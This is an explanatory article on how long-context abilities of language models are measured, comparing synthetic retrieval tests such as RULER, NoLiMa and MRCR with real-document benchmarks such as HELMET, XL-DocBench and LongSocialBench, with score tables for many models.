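The main advantage of synthetic tests is that the tester can change one variable at a time. They can lengthen the filler while keeping the needle and the question the same, or add distractors while keeping the length the same. Real documents of different lengths usually differ in many other ways too. The tester also knows the exact right answer, so they don't have to pay experts to read long documents and then resolve the experts' disagreements.

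Because a program generates the test items, large tests take little work to prepare. RULER has 13 tasks, six lengths and 500 examples per task and length, which adds up to 39,000 items for a model tested at every length. The main expense is running the model. Random content also prevents a model from answering from general knowledge, since nothing in its training could reveal the magic number assigned to "harbor".

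RULER's question-answering tasks offer less protection against this because they use existing public datasets. Hsieh and colleagues therefore also tested Yi without the documents. As they added more irrelevant paragraphs, Yi's score with the documents fell toward its score without them, and some of its answers were the same in both cases. A tester who saw only the score with documents would not have known that Yi was hardly using them.

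These simple tests leave out much of what makes long documents difficult. The question normally specifies what to look for, often in the same words as the needle, whereas a lawyer may ask whether a contract allows early termination without knowing which terms it uses. In a real contract, a later amendment may cancel an earlier clause, or two clauses may conflict, so the model must work out which clause applies after finding the relevant sentences.

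RULER's standard tasks also always have an answer. A model therefore loses no points if it never reports that something is missing, but a contract reviewer often needs to know that a clause is absent. RULER's scoring rewards correct items without directly penalizing wrong ones. GraphWalks is stricter because its F1 score falls when a model adds nodes that do not belong.

Another problem is that developers can generate unlimited practice material for a fixed, public task format. In Mehta and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning a model on short MRCR texts nearly quadrupled its score on long ones. This was legitimate research, and the skill may be useful elsewhere. But a company could do the same before announcing a model, and a buyer could not tell from the score how much of the improvement would carry over to other work.

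Hsieh and colleagues were cautious about RULER for a similar reason. They could not verify that tasks such as variable tracking are good proxies for real tasks, and they recommended RULER as a convenient check that should not take priority over more realistic tests.

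## Controlled experiments on input length

A model may do worse on a longer document for reasons other than length itself. A longer document usually puts the evidence farther from the question and contains more passages that resemble the evidence. It may also give the model more items to count or compare. Researchers separate these causes by keeping the question the same and changing one factor at a time.

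### The position of the evidence

The best-known early experiment is *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and moved that document around the set. Models did best when it was near the beginning or the end and worst when it was in the middle. The set stayed the same length, so the difference came from position. *Context Is What You Need* (Paulsen, 2025), summarizing early work on position, reports that retrieval scores fell from 76% when the key information came first to below the score with no documents when it came a few places later. The dip in the middle is not universal, since GPT-4o had none in Roberts and colleagues' tests.

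*The Position Curse* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) found a different problem with position, which appears even in very short inputs. The researchers asked models to name the item at a given position in a list of 5, 10 or 20 letters or words. With 20 items, the small open model Qwen3.5-9B was right 83.9% of the time when counting from the start and 16.1% when counting from the end, although it could reliably say how many items a list contained. When asked for the second-to-last letter in a list of four, Claude Opus 4.6, with its reasoning turned off, was wrong 27% of the time.

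The researchers suggest that a model can label each item with its number as it reads, but has to subtract to count back from the end. The average accuracy of another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, rose from 63% to 94% when it could write up to 256 tokens of reasoning before answering. A model that gives the wrong second-to-last clause of a 200-page contract might therefore make the same mistake with a one-page contract. A tester who hasn't tried a short version of the same task could easily blame the length.

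### Questions that share no words with the evidence

In most needle tests, the question repeats words from the needle, so the model can find the needle by matching words. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) avoids this overlap. In one item, a sentence in a long book text mentions that a character named Stuart has been vegan for years, and the question asks which character cannot eat brandade. The model has to know that brandade is a fish dish to connect the two.

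NoLiMa measured each model's base score on short texts, to show that the model could connect the question to the relevant passage when there was little text to search. It set the threshold for effective length at 85% of that score. All 13 models tested had advertised windows of at least 128K tokens, but at 32K, 11 of them scored less than half their base score. GPT-4o, one of the best, fell from 99.3 to 69.7. This was below its threshold of 84.4, so its effective length on this test was less than 32K.

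*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports scores for two small open models on NoLiMa and one of RULER's question-answering tasks.

| Model and test | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, RULER question answering | 86.4 | 82.4 | 80.8 | 77.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NoLiMa | 36.7 | 32.9 | 27.2 | 17.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, RULER question answering | 85.2 | 80.0 | 77.0 | 75.4 |
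| Qwen3-4B, NoLiMa | 30.6 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 4.0 |

When input length grew from 4K to 32K tokens, Qwen3-4B kept 88% of its RULER score but only 13% of its NoLiMa score. Someone who had seen only the RULER results would have expected a much smaller loss on NoLiMa.

Both models also did badly on NoLiMa at 4K. They may have lacked some of the necessary general knowledge, but that can't be the whole explanation, because adjusting Qwen2.5-7B's position encoding to suit the question raised its 4K score from 36.7 to 56.5. At least some of the time, the model must have had the knowledge but failed to use the right sentence.

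### Length with perfect retrieval

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested whether a longer input hurts a model's performance even when the model has no trouble finding the evidence. They split each short problem into evidence and a question, then put filler between the two. The four tasks were adding three of 50 listed variables, solving school mathematics problems, answering multiple-choice questions and writing a short program.

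With 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite the evidence and question word for word for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy on those problems fell by 24.2%. The researchers tested recitation in a separate prompt, so the result shows that the model could copy the evidence when asked, but not that it used all of the evidence when solving the problem.

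The essays might also have distracted the model, so the researchers replaced them with spaces. In a further experiment, they masked the filler so that the attention operation skipped it. With masking, the model attends to exactly the same tokens as in the short version, but the evidence is farther from the question. This table shows accuracy without filler and with 30,000 tokens of it, using masked filler for the open models and spaces for the closed ones.

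| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, masked | Mistral 7B, masked | GPT-4o, spaces | Gemini 2.0, spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding variables | 97.0 → 47.0 | 66.0 → 32.0 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| School mathematics | 86.1 → 66.5 | 64.5 → 49.4 | 87.8 → 80.8 | 83.2 → 89.4 |
| Multiple choice | 62.8 → 41.7 | 53.8 → 42.0 | 82.4 → 81.4 | 81.9 → 78.0 |
| Programming | 57.3 → 7.3 | 34.8 → 26.9 | 68.3 → 65.2 | 86.0 → 84.2 |

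Masking rules out distraction and the spreading of attention over more tokens, so distance is the likely cause. This fits An and colleagues' finding that long distances between tokens are rare in training.

In another version, the researchers put the spaces before the evidence, so the evidence and question were adjacent. Llama still lost up to 20% and Mistral up to 17%. Du and colleagues take this as proof that length alone does harm, but the result is less clear than the one with masking. In a model with rotary encoding, position affects attention only through the distance between tokens, and the distances within the problem had not changed. The loss must therefore have come from attention to the spaces or to any tokens before them. Thousands of consecutive spaces are also a strange input that would seldom appear in training data.

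Scores fell little for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, and Gemini improved at mathematics. The exception was a Claude model, whose score on the multiple-choice questions fell from 82.2 to 14.6. Random guessing among four options would score about 25, so the model was probably refusing to answer or using the wrong format.

The experiment also led to a simple remedy, in which the model copies out the relevant evidence and then solves the problem in a new prompt containing only the copied text. With 26,250 tokens of essay filler, this raised Mistral's mathematics score from 35.5 to 66.7. GPT-4o had lost less to begin with, so its gain was smaller, from 68.4 to 72.4 on a RULER question-answering task at 32K tokens. The method helps only if the model copies the right evidence.

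### Adding irrelevant text to ordinary questions

In *CONTEXT-LENGTH ROBUSTNESS IN QUESTION ANSWERING MODELS*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) ran a similar experiment on much shorter inputs. They kept up to 256 tokens of text around the answer and put unrelated passages before that text, up to a total of 2,048 tokens. They used 200 questions from SQuAD, where the answer is in one passage, and 200 from HotpotQA, where the model has to combine facts from several passages.

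| Model and questions | 256 tokens | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SQuAD | 63.5 | 59.0 | 59.5 | 57.0 |
| GPT-4.1, HotpotQA | 57.5 | 40.5 | 33.0 | 30.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, SQuAD | 54.5 | 54.5 | 55.5 | 52.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, HotpotQA | 50.5 | 32.0 | 26.0 | 26.0 |

GPT-4.1 lost 27 points on HotpotQA while using about 0.2% of its advertised context window. In these results, the HotpotQA loss is more than four times the SQuAD loss for GPT-4.1 and almost ten times for the smaller model, although the abstract describes it as nearly twice.

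The HotpotQA result is hard to interpret because 256 tokens around the answer may not include the other passage that the question depends on. In that case, the model had only part of the evidence from the start and had to guess the rest from general knowledge, and the added passages may have misled it. This would still be a weakness, but it would not show that GPT-4.1 fails to combine two facts that are both in a 2,048-token input.

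Dhara and Sheth offer a rough model in which evidence receives attention in proportion to its share of the text. Lengthening the input from 256 to 2,048 tokens would cut that share to one eighth, and the factor would be squared, to 1/64, for a question that needs two facts. GPT-4.1 actually kept 90% of its score on SQuAD, where questions need one fact, and 53% on HotpotQA, where they need two. Dhara and Sheth's model correctly predicts which task loses more, but it greatly overestimates the loss because trained attention favors relevant tokens.

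### Distractors and the order of the text

Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025), in *Context Rot*, tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3. They kept the tasks simple as the input grew, but performance still fell in "surprising and non-uniform ways". The researchers worked for Chroma, which sells software that retrieves a few relevant passages so the model doesn't have to read everything. Chroma therefore benefits if buyers distrust long inputs, which is a reason to look for independent confirmation. NoLiMa provides it for one cause of the decline.

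One of Chroma's comparisons changed only the order of the surrounding text. According to the tianpan.co blog post *The Right-Edge Accuracy Drop* (2026), all 18 models retrieved information less accurately from coherent documents than from shuffled versions of them. This is surprising, since an unrelated sentence should stand out more in an orderly essay. If the result holds for newer models, tests that use random filler will overestimate how well models perform on real documents.

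Distractors can do more harm than added length, as they did in Epoch AI's tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Harder tasks at the same length

Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH*, kept the input at about 128,000 tokens and made the task harder. The input is a list of about 26,000 random eight-letter strings, or "words". In the basic task, the model has to find the only five consecutive words that are in alphabetical order. The researchers made this harder in two ways:

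- They asked for the longest alphabetical run without saying how long it was.
- They added eight near-misses, which are five-word runs with one pair of words in the wrong order.

These are the percentages of correct answers on 100 lists per task, with each model at its high reasoning setting.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the five-word run | 97 | 62 | 43 |
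| Find the longest run | 23 | 12 | 2 |
| Find the five-word run, with near-misses scattered through the list | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Find the five-word run, with near-misses grouped around it | 98 | 70 | 64 |

The near-misses make up only about 40 of the 26,000 words, yet scattering them reduced Opus 4.6's score from 97% to 1%. Grouping them around the answer restored the score. The researchers speculate that the group forms a distinctive region that the model can find quickly and then check carefully. If so, the model can tell a correct run from a near-miss, but not reliably when the candidates are spread over 128,000 tokens.

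The main cause of failure was running out of output tokens, which the researchers limited to 16,000, including reasoning. When they raised the limit to 128,000, GPT-5.4's score on the basic task rose from 62% to 92%. They then switched to shorter words, so that about 60,000 words fit into the same number of input tokens, and GPT-5.4's score fell to 10%. Raising the output limit also improved scores on the harder versions, but they never reached the score on the basic task.

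A programmer could solve all these tasks with a short script, so the scores are weak evidence of how well an agent that can run code would perform. But they show that token count is a poor measure of difficulty, even within one type of task. For a deployed model, two contracts of equal length would probably differ in difficulty if only one had many clauses that almost match the question.

### Can a context window fail at 100 tokens?

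Paulsen defines the "maximum effective context window" as the largest number of tokens a model can be given before its performance on a given type of problem begins to fall measurably. He makes the boldest claim in this literature, reporting that a few leading models failed with as few as 100 tokens of context, that most had degraded severely by 1,000, and that effective windows were up to 99% smaller than advertised.

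He tested 11 models, including GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on lists of invented facts such as "Abigail Holmes has 19 red balloons." There were four types of question:

1. How many objects does a named person have?
2. How many objects are there of a given color or type?
3. How many objects are there in total?
4. Who has objects of a given color or type? Sort those people by name and join their numbers into one long string.

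Paulsen then added more facts and recorded when the answers became wrong. For the first question, this mostly tests length, because the model always needs one fact. For the other three, adding facts also gives the model more work. A fact is roughly ten tokens, so for the third question the model has to sum about ten numbers in a 100-token list and about 100 in a 1,000-token list.

Only an exact total counts as correct, so small errors compound as they do in the lease example. A model that handled each number correctly 99% of the time would get only 13% of totals right when adding 200 numbers. Its accuracy would fall sharply within 2,000 tokens even if it could read a million tokens perfectly.

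Paulsen's results suggest that the main difficulty was the work each question required rather than the length of the input. Accuracy on the first question, which required looking up one person's balloons, was high enough that he grouped the results in steps of 5,000 tokens, compared with 100 for the other questions. A model that can do this lookup in a list of several thousand tokens has not reached the end of its usable context at 100 tokens.

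All the models also did better at adding up objects of one color or type than at adding up everything. Paulsen had expected the opposite, because selecting the objects is an extra step. He interpreted the result as more evidence against large contexts, since the selected list is shorter. But the input was equally long for both questions. With nine colors, a question about one color requires adding only about 11 of the 100 numbers, so the smaller amount of arithmetic is a simpler explanation.

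A few additional comparisons would separate the two causes.

| Comparison | Expected result if length is the cause | Expected result if the work is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Keep ten facts and add unrelated text | Accuracy falls | Accuracy stays about the same |
| Keep 100 facts but make each sentence three times as long | Accuracy falls | Accuracy stays about the same |
| Replace 100 sentences with a bare list of their numbers | Accuracy rises | Accuracy stays low |
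| Let the model add with a calculator | Accuracy stays low | Accuracy rises |

The first comparison provides the most important missing baseline, the model's score on the same ten facts with nothing added. If the model already fails there, the task is too hard for it at any length. If it fails only after the tester adds unrelated text, the added text is responsible. Both causes could also contribute, and each comparison would then show part of the loss.

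A separate problem with the 99% figure is that it depends heavily on the size of the advertised window. On the last three questions, Paulsen's longest inputs were only about 3,600 tokens, or 0.36% of a one-million-token window. A model with a window that size would have shown a gap of more than 99% even with a perfect score at every tested length. Many models did fail within the tested range, but if a company doubled a model's advertised window without changing any of its answers, the gap would grow.

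The definition also depends on the amount of testing, because more trials make a smaller decline measurable. NoLiMa's fixed threshold of 85% does not have this problem.

Paulsen shows that the usable length varies greatly with the task, and that a model's rank on one task may not carry over to another. OpenAI's o4-mini was among the best at adding up selected objects and among the worst at looking up one person. Paulsen's advice to split such jobs into smaller pieces is sensible. A business that asks a model to total hundreds of invoices in one prompt will probably get wrong answers. A model with a larger window will not help, so the business should divide the list or let the model use a calculator.

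### Causes of failure in newer models

The masking experiment is the strongest evidence that distance alone can reduce accuracy, but it covers only two small models. In the version with spaces, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 mostly lost a few points or none, which suggests that better training removes much of the effect. There is little reason to assume that the leading models of late 2026 have losses as large as those of Llama 3.1 8B.

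In a more recent test, *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) hid two related facts among thousands of dissimilar ones and asked a question that required both. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered at least 98% correctly at every length up to one million characters, or roughly 200,000 tokens. Neither that length nor the need to combine two facts caused these models much difficulty when the filler was easy to ignore.

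The researchers also adapted NoLiMa, asking models either for an answer alone or for an answer and the line numbers of the evidence. For inputs of 300,000 to 900,000 characters, asking for line numbers raised the accuracy of the Claude Sonnet and Gemini models by 9 to 19 points, so their accuracy without it was at most 81 to 91%. The samples were small, with 16 combinations of planted sentence and position at each length, but the gains suggest that some of these models still had trouble with questions worded differently from the evidence.

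One version of the test also included the fact linking the evidence to the question, such as a sentence saying that brandade contains fish. Of the open models, GLM-5.2 answered 79% correctly in this version and GPT-OSS-120B only 28%, so a deployer cannot assume that two recent models will have similar trouble with long inputs.

Leading models from earlier in 2026 failed on scattered near-misses and large searches, even though some of them did well on the basic task at the same length. None of these experiments includes GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1. Astra's near-perfect MRCR scores show that it can tell eight similar items apart in a long conversation, a related skill, but they don't show how it would handle thousands of candidates or a question that shares no words with the evidence.

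A deployer can run a basic version of these experiments on any new model by asking a question first with only the relevant pages and then with the whole document. If the model fails both times, the task is too hard or the question is unclear. If it succeeds only with the relevant pages, the rest of the document is causing the failure, and sending fewer pages should help.

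## Tests on real documents, and whether retrieval scores predict them

Controlled experiments can isolate the cause of a failure, but most use lists, random codes or filler. Tests on real documents are closer to what deployers need, because deployers work with annual reports, contracts and long discussions. Scores on synthetic retrieval tests are related to scores on real documents, but models with near-perfect retrieval scores vary widely on real documents, so deployers can't rely on the cheaper synthetic tests alone.

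### The main tests and their scores

LongBench v2 has 503 multiple-choice questions on texts of 8,000 to two million words, according to Qin and colleagues. People wrote the questions and answers, which cover documents, conversation histories and code. The benchmark is difficult for small models, as Mehta and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-7B showed.

*LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 models on 1,500 English and Chinese questions about documents of 8K to 256K tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 73.4, just ahead of GPT-5 with 72.6. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones would probably do better. MiniMax-Text-01 had the largest advertised window of the 46, at four million tokens, but scored 45.0, lower than GPT-4o, which scored 49.4 with a window of 128,000.

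Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell only slightly with length, from 74.5 on the 8K documents to 71.8 on the 256K ones. The kind of question mattered more than the length. Models scored 7 to 11 points lower on questions that required combining evidence from the whole document than on questions whose answer was in one place.

*GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, a page by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, lists evaluations of professional document reasoning and medical long-context reasoning. The company's general long-context test has only 100 questions, each on about 100,000 tokens of text. A score of 70% has a standard error of 4.6 points, so a gap of a few points between two models may be due to chance.

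*XL-DocBench* (2026) has the longest material, with 1,519 questions on regulations, financial reports, clinical guidelines, technical manuals and similar documents. The median length is 211 pages, and the longest set of documents has 2,303 pages. Language models drafted the questions, then 194 human experts checked the answers and marked the pages that support them. This table shows the results when each model received the extracted text, up to 80% of its context window.

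| Model | Context window | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 128K | 29.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 256K | 22.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 256K | 30.9 |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 256K | 32.0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 256K | 35.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1M | 37.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1M | 39.8 |

The two models with the largest windows did best. This is partly expected, because the documents average about 227,000 tokens and DeepSeek-V3.2 could receive only about 102,000. But the models differ in many other ways, and scores among those with the same 256K window ranged from 22.3 to 35.8, a wider spread than the 10 points between DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The million-token models also did worse on longer documents, so cut-off text does not explain all the errors.

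A system that searched for relevant pages and gave only those to GPT-5.4 raised its score to 44.0, the best result. Two other search systems lowered GPT-5.4's score to 35.0 and 32.2.

RULER's standard tasks always have an answer, but XL-DocBench includes 218 questions whose answers are not in the documents. On the questions that the benchmark classifies as unanswerable, Claude Opus 4.6 was right 66.8% of the time and GPT-5.2 was right 83.6% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model in the table, was therefore more likely than the weaker GPT-5.2 to give an answer that the documents did not support.

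*LongSocialBench* (Liu, Hakkani-Tür and colleagues, 2026) uses 94 complete online discussions with a median length of about 73,000 tokens. Its 1,462 multiple-choice questions are about how people respond to one another. One asks where the longest chain of replies turns from a debate about class and privilege to an argument about company wages. Searching for "class" or "wages" doesn't help, because both words appear throughout the discussion.

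Claude Opus 4.7 had the best result of any model, 63.0%, when prompted to rule out wrong options first. Five human readers averaged 72.4%. Llama 4 Scout, with an advertised window of ten million tokens, averaged 41.3% across the six question types, slightly below the 42.0% average of GPT-OSS-120B, which has a 128K window. No discussion was longer than 119,000 tokens, so the rest of Scout's window went unused.

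The researchers also tested how much of the difficulty lay in finding the evidence. On a sample of 510 questions, Opus 4.7 was right 63.1% of the time when given the full discussion and 66.7% when also told which part was relevant. It reached 81.4% when each comment was labeled with how it counted under the question's rule, and 98.6% with both kinds of help. Most of its errors came from misjudging comments, and retrieval tests do not measure how well a model judges them.

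### Evidence scope, dispersion and reasoning depth

Qin and colleagues studied why questions about equally long documents differ in difficulty. Their benchmark, LURCH, has 6,550 questions from 17 existing sources, including LongBench v2 and LongBench Pro. The documents are 32K to 256K tokens long, with a median of 103K. The evidence for each question makes up a median of 0.66% of the document.

They measured three properties of each question. Let L be the length of the document in tokens, S the number of tokens of evidence, and H the distance from the start of the first piece of evidence to the end of the last. Then

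evidence scope = S ÷ L,

evidence dispersion = (H − S) ÷ (L − S).

Scope is the share of the document that is evidence. Dispersion is the share of the remaining text that lies between the first and last pieces of evidence. It is 0 when all the evidence is in one block and 1 when the document's first and last tokens are both evidence.

Suppose the answer depends on two 500-token passages in a 100,000-token contract, and the distance from the start of the first to the end of the second is 60,000 tokens. S is 1,000, so the scope is 1%. The dispersion is 59,000 ÷ 99,000, or about 0.6. If the two passages were next to each other, the scope would still be 1% but the dispersion would be 0. The formula does not measure how the evidence is arranged between its two ends, so nine passages at the start of a document and one at the end would have about the same dispersion as ten spread evenly through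 it.

Reasoning depth is the number of steps in the longest chain in which each step depends on the result of the previous one. Reading a date from a lease has a depth of 1. Deciding which of two leases ends first has a depth of 2, because the model can look up the two dates independently but needs both before it can compare them. Finding the earliest date among 40 leases also has a depth of 2, although it requires much more evidence.

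The researchers then tested four models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and fitted this equation:

expected score = σ(α_task + α_model + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃ + β₄x₄), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)).

The two α terms account for differences in task difficulty and model strength. The four x terms are the logarithms of length, scope, dispersion and depth, each rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1. All four coefficients are negative, including −0.21 for scope, −0.11 for length and −0.10 for depth. An increase of one standard deviation in scope lowers an expected score of 85% to about 82%.

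This table shows the predicted change in score when one property moves from the 25th to the 75th percentile within a task and the others stay the same.

| Property | Change in score (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence scope | −2.1 | −3.1 to −1.2 |
| Document length | −1.7 | −2.5 to −0.8 |
| Reasoning depth | −1.6 | −2.4 to −0.9 |
| Evidence dispersion | −1.1 | −1.8 to −0.4 |

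Scope and depth matter about as much as length. None of these effects is large, partly because each comes from comparing typical questions within one task. The properties also predict individual scores poorly. Adding all three to an equation that already included the task, the model and the length reduced its prediction error by only 0.6%. Knowing a question's task improved the predictions far more than knowing the document's length.

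Qin and colleagues report that longer documents lower scores "sharply" when the evidence is dispersed, and that scores stay relatively stable when it is localized. Their figures support the direction of this claim, but the drop is hardly sharp. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of length lowered the predicted score by 2.0 points for questions with high dispersion and by 1.1 points for those with low dispersion. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored slightly higher on longer documents when dispersion was low and slightly lower when it was high. The difference might be larger for documents of a million tokens, but LURCH includes none longer than 256K.

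The effects add up. Questions high in both scope and dispersion scored 6.5 points lower than questions low in both, relative to the average for each task and model. The researchers also conclude that a question with moderately high values on all three properties is harder than one with an extreme value on just one, but this is less certain. Questions with three moderately high values scored 5.4 points below average, compared with 2.8 points below for those with one extreme value, but the first group has only 164 questions and the confidence intervals overlap widely.

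These results are correlational, as the researchers say. They compared different questions about different documents, and a question with scattered evidence may be harder for some other reason. Adding irrelevant text to a document both increases its length and lowers its scope, so no single coefficient predicts the effect of padding. The measurements are also imprecise. Two language models that estimated reasoning depth agreed on 66% of the questions.

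### How well needle tests predicted real tasks

*HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024), the most direct comparison of synthetic and real tasks, tested 59 models at five lengths up to 128K tokens. Besides synthetic retrieval, the tasks included answering questions about novels, summarizing legal cases, ranking search results, answering with citations, and learning to classify text from thousands of examples.

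For 35 of the models, the researchers compared the ranking on each synthetic test with the ranking on real tasks, all at 128K. They used Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (n × (n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relationship. The original needle test had a correlation of at most 0.8 with any type of real task. RULER's average score did little better, staying below 0.85 throughout.

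With 35 models, a correlation of 0.8 means that a model's two ranks typically differ by about six places, though 0.8 is considered high in many fields. A needle test could therefore help a deployer avoid the weakest models but would be a poor way to choose among the best five.

The main reason is that most models scored close to either 100 or zero on the needle test. The test could not rank the many models with perfect scores, even when they differed greatly on other tasks. These are some of the results at 128K.

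| Model | Needle test | Questions on retrieved passages | Ranking search results | Answers with citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 70.2 | 50.0 | 44.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100 | 56.2 | 24.5 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 59.5 | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2 7B | 100 | 47.4 | 5.9 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 36.2 | 71.1 | 59.7 | 43.6 |
| Qwen2 57B | 36.0 | 12.7 | 0.0 | 1.1 |

Four models had perfect scores on the needle test, but their scores for answers with citations ranged from 2.4 to 44.3. Llama 3.1 8B had a perfect needle score at every length, even though its citation score fell from 36.3 at 8K to 2.9 at 128K.

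Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2 57B had almost the same low needle score, but Gemini was among the best models on the real tasks, while Qwen2 failed at nearly everything. Since Gemini had scored 94.4 on RULER at the same length in Hsieh and colleagues' tests, its low needle score here probably had more to do with how it responded to this prompt than with whether it could find the text.

Harder synthetic tests predicted real tasks better. On one of them, the version of RULER that surrounds the needle with similar needles, the models' scores were spread between 0 and 100. The best predictor was answering questions from retrieved passages. Yen and colleagues filled the input with passages that a search engine returned for the question, so even the useless ones were on the right topic. Scores on HotpotQA, one set of these questions, were almost linearly related to scores on questions about whole novels.

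Even so, no single test predicted performance in every category. Scores for citing sources and for learning from examples correlated poorly with scores in the other categories. GPT-4o was best at citing sources and Gemini 1.5 Pro at ranking search results. Deployers who need cited answers should therefore test models on that task directly.

HELMET also shows that a larger window can help a great deal when the alternative is to leave out part of a document. GPT-4o's score on questions about long documents rose from 41.8 at 8K to 59.3 at 128K. HELMET cut off the end of each document to fit the shorter lengths, so the longer versions were more likely to contain the answer.

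### Claude Opus 4.7

None of the models tested in HELMET is current. Anthropic released a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.7, in April 2026. The technology site All Things How lists the model's scores from Anthropic's system card, which describes the model's tests and risks.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| MRCR v2, eight needles, 256K | 91.9 | 59.2 |
| MRCR v2, eight needles, 1M | 78.3 | 32.2 |
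| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 80.8 | 87.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder software tasks) | 53.4 | 64.3 |
| BrowseComp (finding facts on the web) | 83.7 | 79.3 |
| DeepSearchQA (research questions) | 91.3 | 89.1 |

The new model was much worse at telling similar passages apart in a long conversation, but much better at programming. In its announcement, Anthropic reported that the model was a more effective finance analyst than Opus 4.6 in internal tests and had a leading score on GDPval-AA, an outside evaluation of office work. A customer quoted there said its long-context performance was the most consistent of any model the customer had tested. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reported that Anthropic's chart showed it ahead of Opus 4.6 on a number of benchmarks.

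The new tokenizer might explain part of the drop in MRCR scores. If the test fixes the amount of text rather than the number of tokens, an input that was one million tokens under the old tokenizer could become as many as 1.35 million and no longer fit in the window. Overflow cannot explain the result at 256K, where even the higher token count would fill only about a third of the window.

Anthropic's Boris Cherny did not dispute the decline. He wrote that Anthropic had kept MRCR in the system card "for scientific honesty" but was phasing it out, because it relies on "stacking distractors to trick the model" and people do not use long contexts that way. He called GraphWalks a better measure of applied reasoning and said Anthropic would report it for future models. By July, the system card for Claude Opus 5 listed neither test.

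Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a bad score, but the timing makes Cherny's argument less persuasive. HELMET also provides evidence against it, since adding distractors made synthetic tests better predictors of real work. Real documents often contain near-duplicates too, such as successive versions of the same clause.

The case shows that a model can lose a third of its MRCR score at 256K while improving at other valuable work. It is not evidence that Opus 4.7 reads long documents better than Opus 4.6, because the programming tests measure much besides long-context ability, and scores fell slightly on both tests that involve gathering information from many sources.

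### Retrieval and real-document scores side by side

This table shows several newer models' scores on retrieval and on real documents. The GPT-6 Astra figures come from OpenAI, the GPT-5.4 RULER figures from Sandlund, and the Gemini 2.5 Pro retrieval figures from Epoch AI's tests.

| Model | Synthetic retrieval | Real documents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | MRCR v2, eight needles: 100 at 256K–512K, 96.3 at 512K–1M | No score in the studies above |
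| Claude Opus 4.7 | MRCR v2, eight needles: 59.2 at 256K, 32.2 at 1M | LongSocialBench: 63.0, best of 18 models |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | MRCR v2, eight needles: 91.9 at 256K, 78.3 at 1M | XL-DocBench: 39.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | RULER: 95.4 at 320K | XL-DocBench: 37.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | One passage among seven distractors: above 80 only at 8K | LongBench Pro: 74.5 at 8K, 71.8 at 256K |

The scores in the last column come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the models. Within a row, the two columns often give opposite impressions of a model. GPT-5.4 looks almost perfect on RULER but gets most XL-DocBench questions wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro seems unable to handle more than 8K tokens on the retrieval test, but it did nearly as well on real documents of 256K tokens as on those of 8K.

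The table also has gaps. XL-DocBench did not include Opus 4.7, and LongSocialBench did not include Opus 4.6, so neither benchmark can be used to compare the two models directly. GPT-6 Astra is the strongest on retrieval but has no result on real documents, so a buyer would have to infer its performance there from the retrieval test, which has been a poor guide for other models.

### Strengths and faults of both kinds of test

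Yen and colleagues still recommend synthetic tests as a sanity check while a model is in development. Qwen2 57B's low needle score, for example, was an early sign that the model could not use 128K tokens for anything. A failure is much more informative than a pass and should prompt a closer look, though that may clear the model, as it did for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

A model may be able to answer questions about real documents from its training alone, which it cannot do with random codes. XL-DocBench removed questions that a model could answer without the documents, and this filter rejected more candidates than any other. Qin and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to filter questions in the same way, but the newer models they tested may have been trained on material that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not. HELMET includes novels with the characters' names changed, which makes questions about them harder to answer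 from memory.

Multiple-choice questions give models another way to succeed without reading. On LongSocialBench, the 18 models averaged 43.9% with the full discussion. Liu and colleagues reported 38.0%, only about six points lower, when they withheld the discussion. When they kept the discussion and removed the answer choices, accuracy fell by 7.6 points but the ranking of the models stayed the same. Multiple choice seems to have inflated the scores without favoring particular models.

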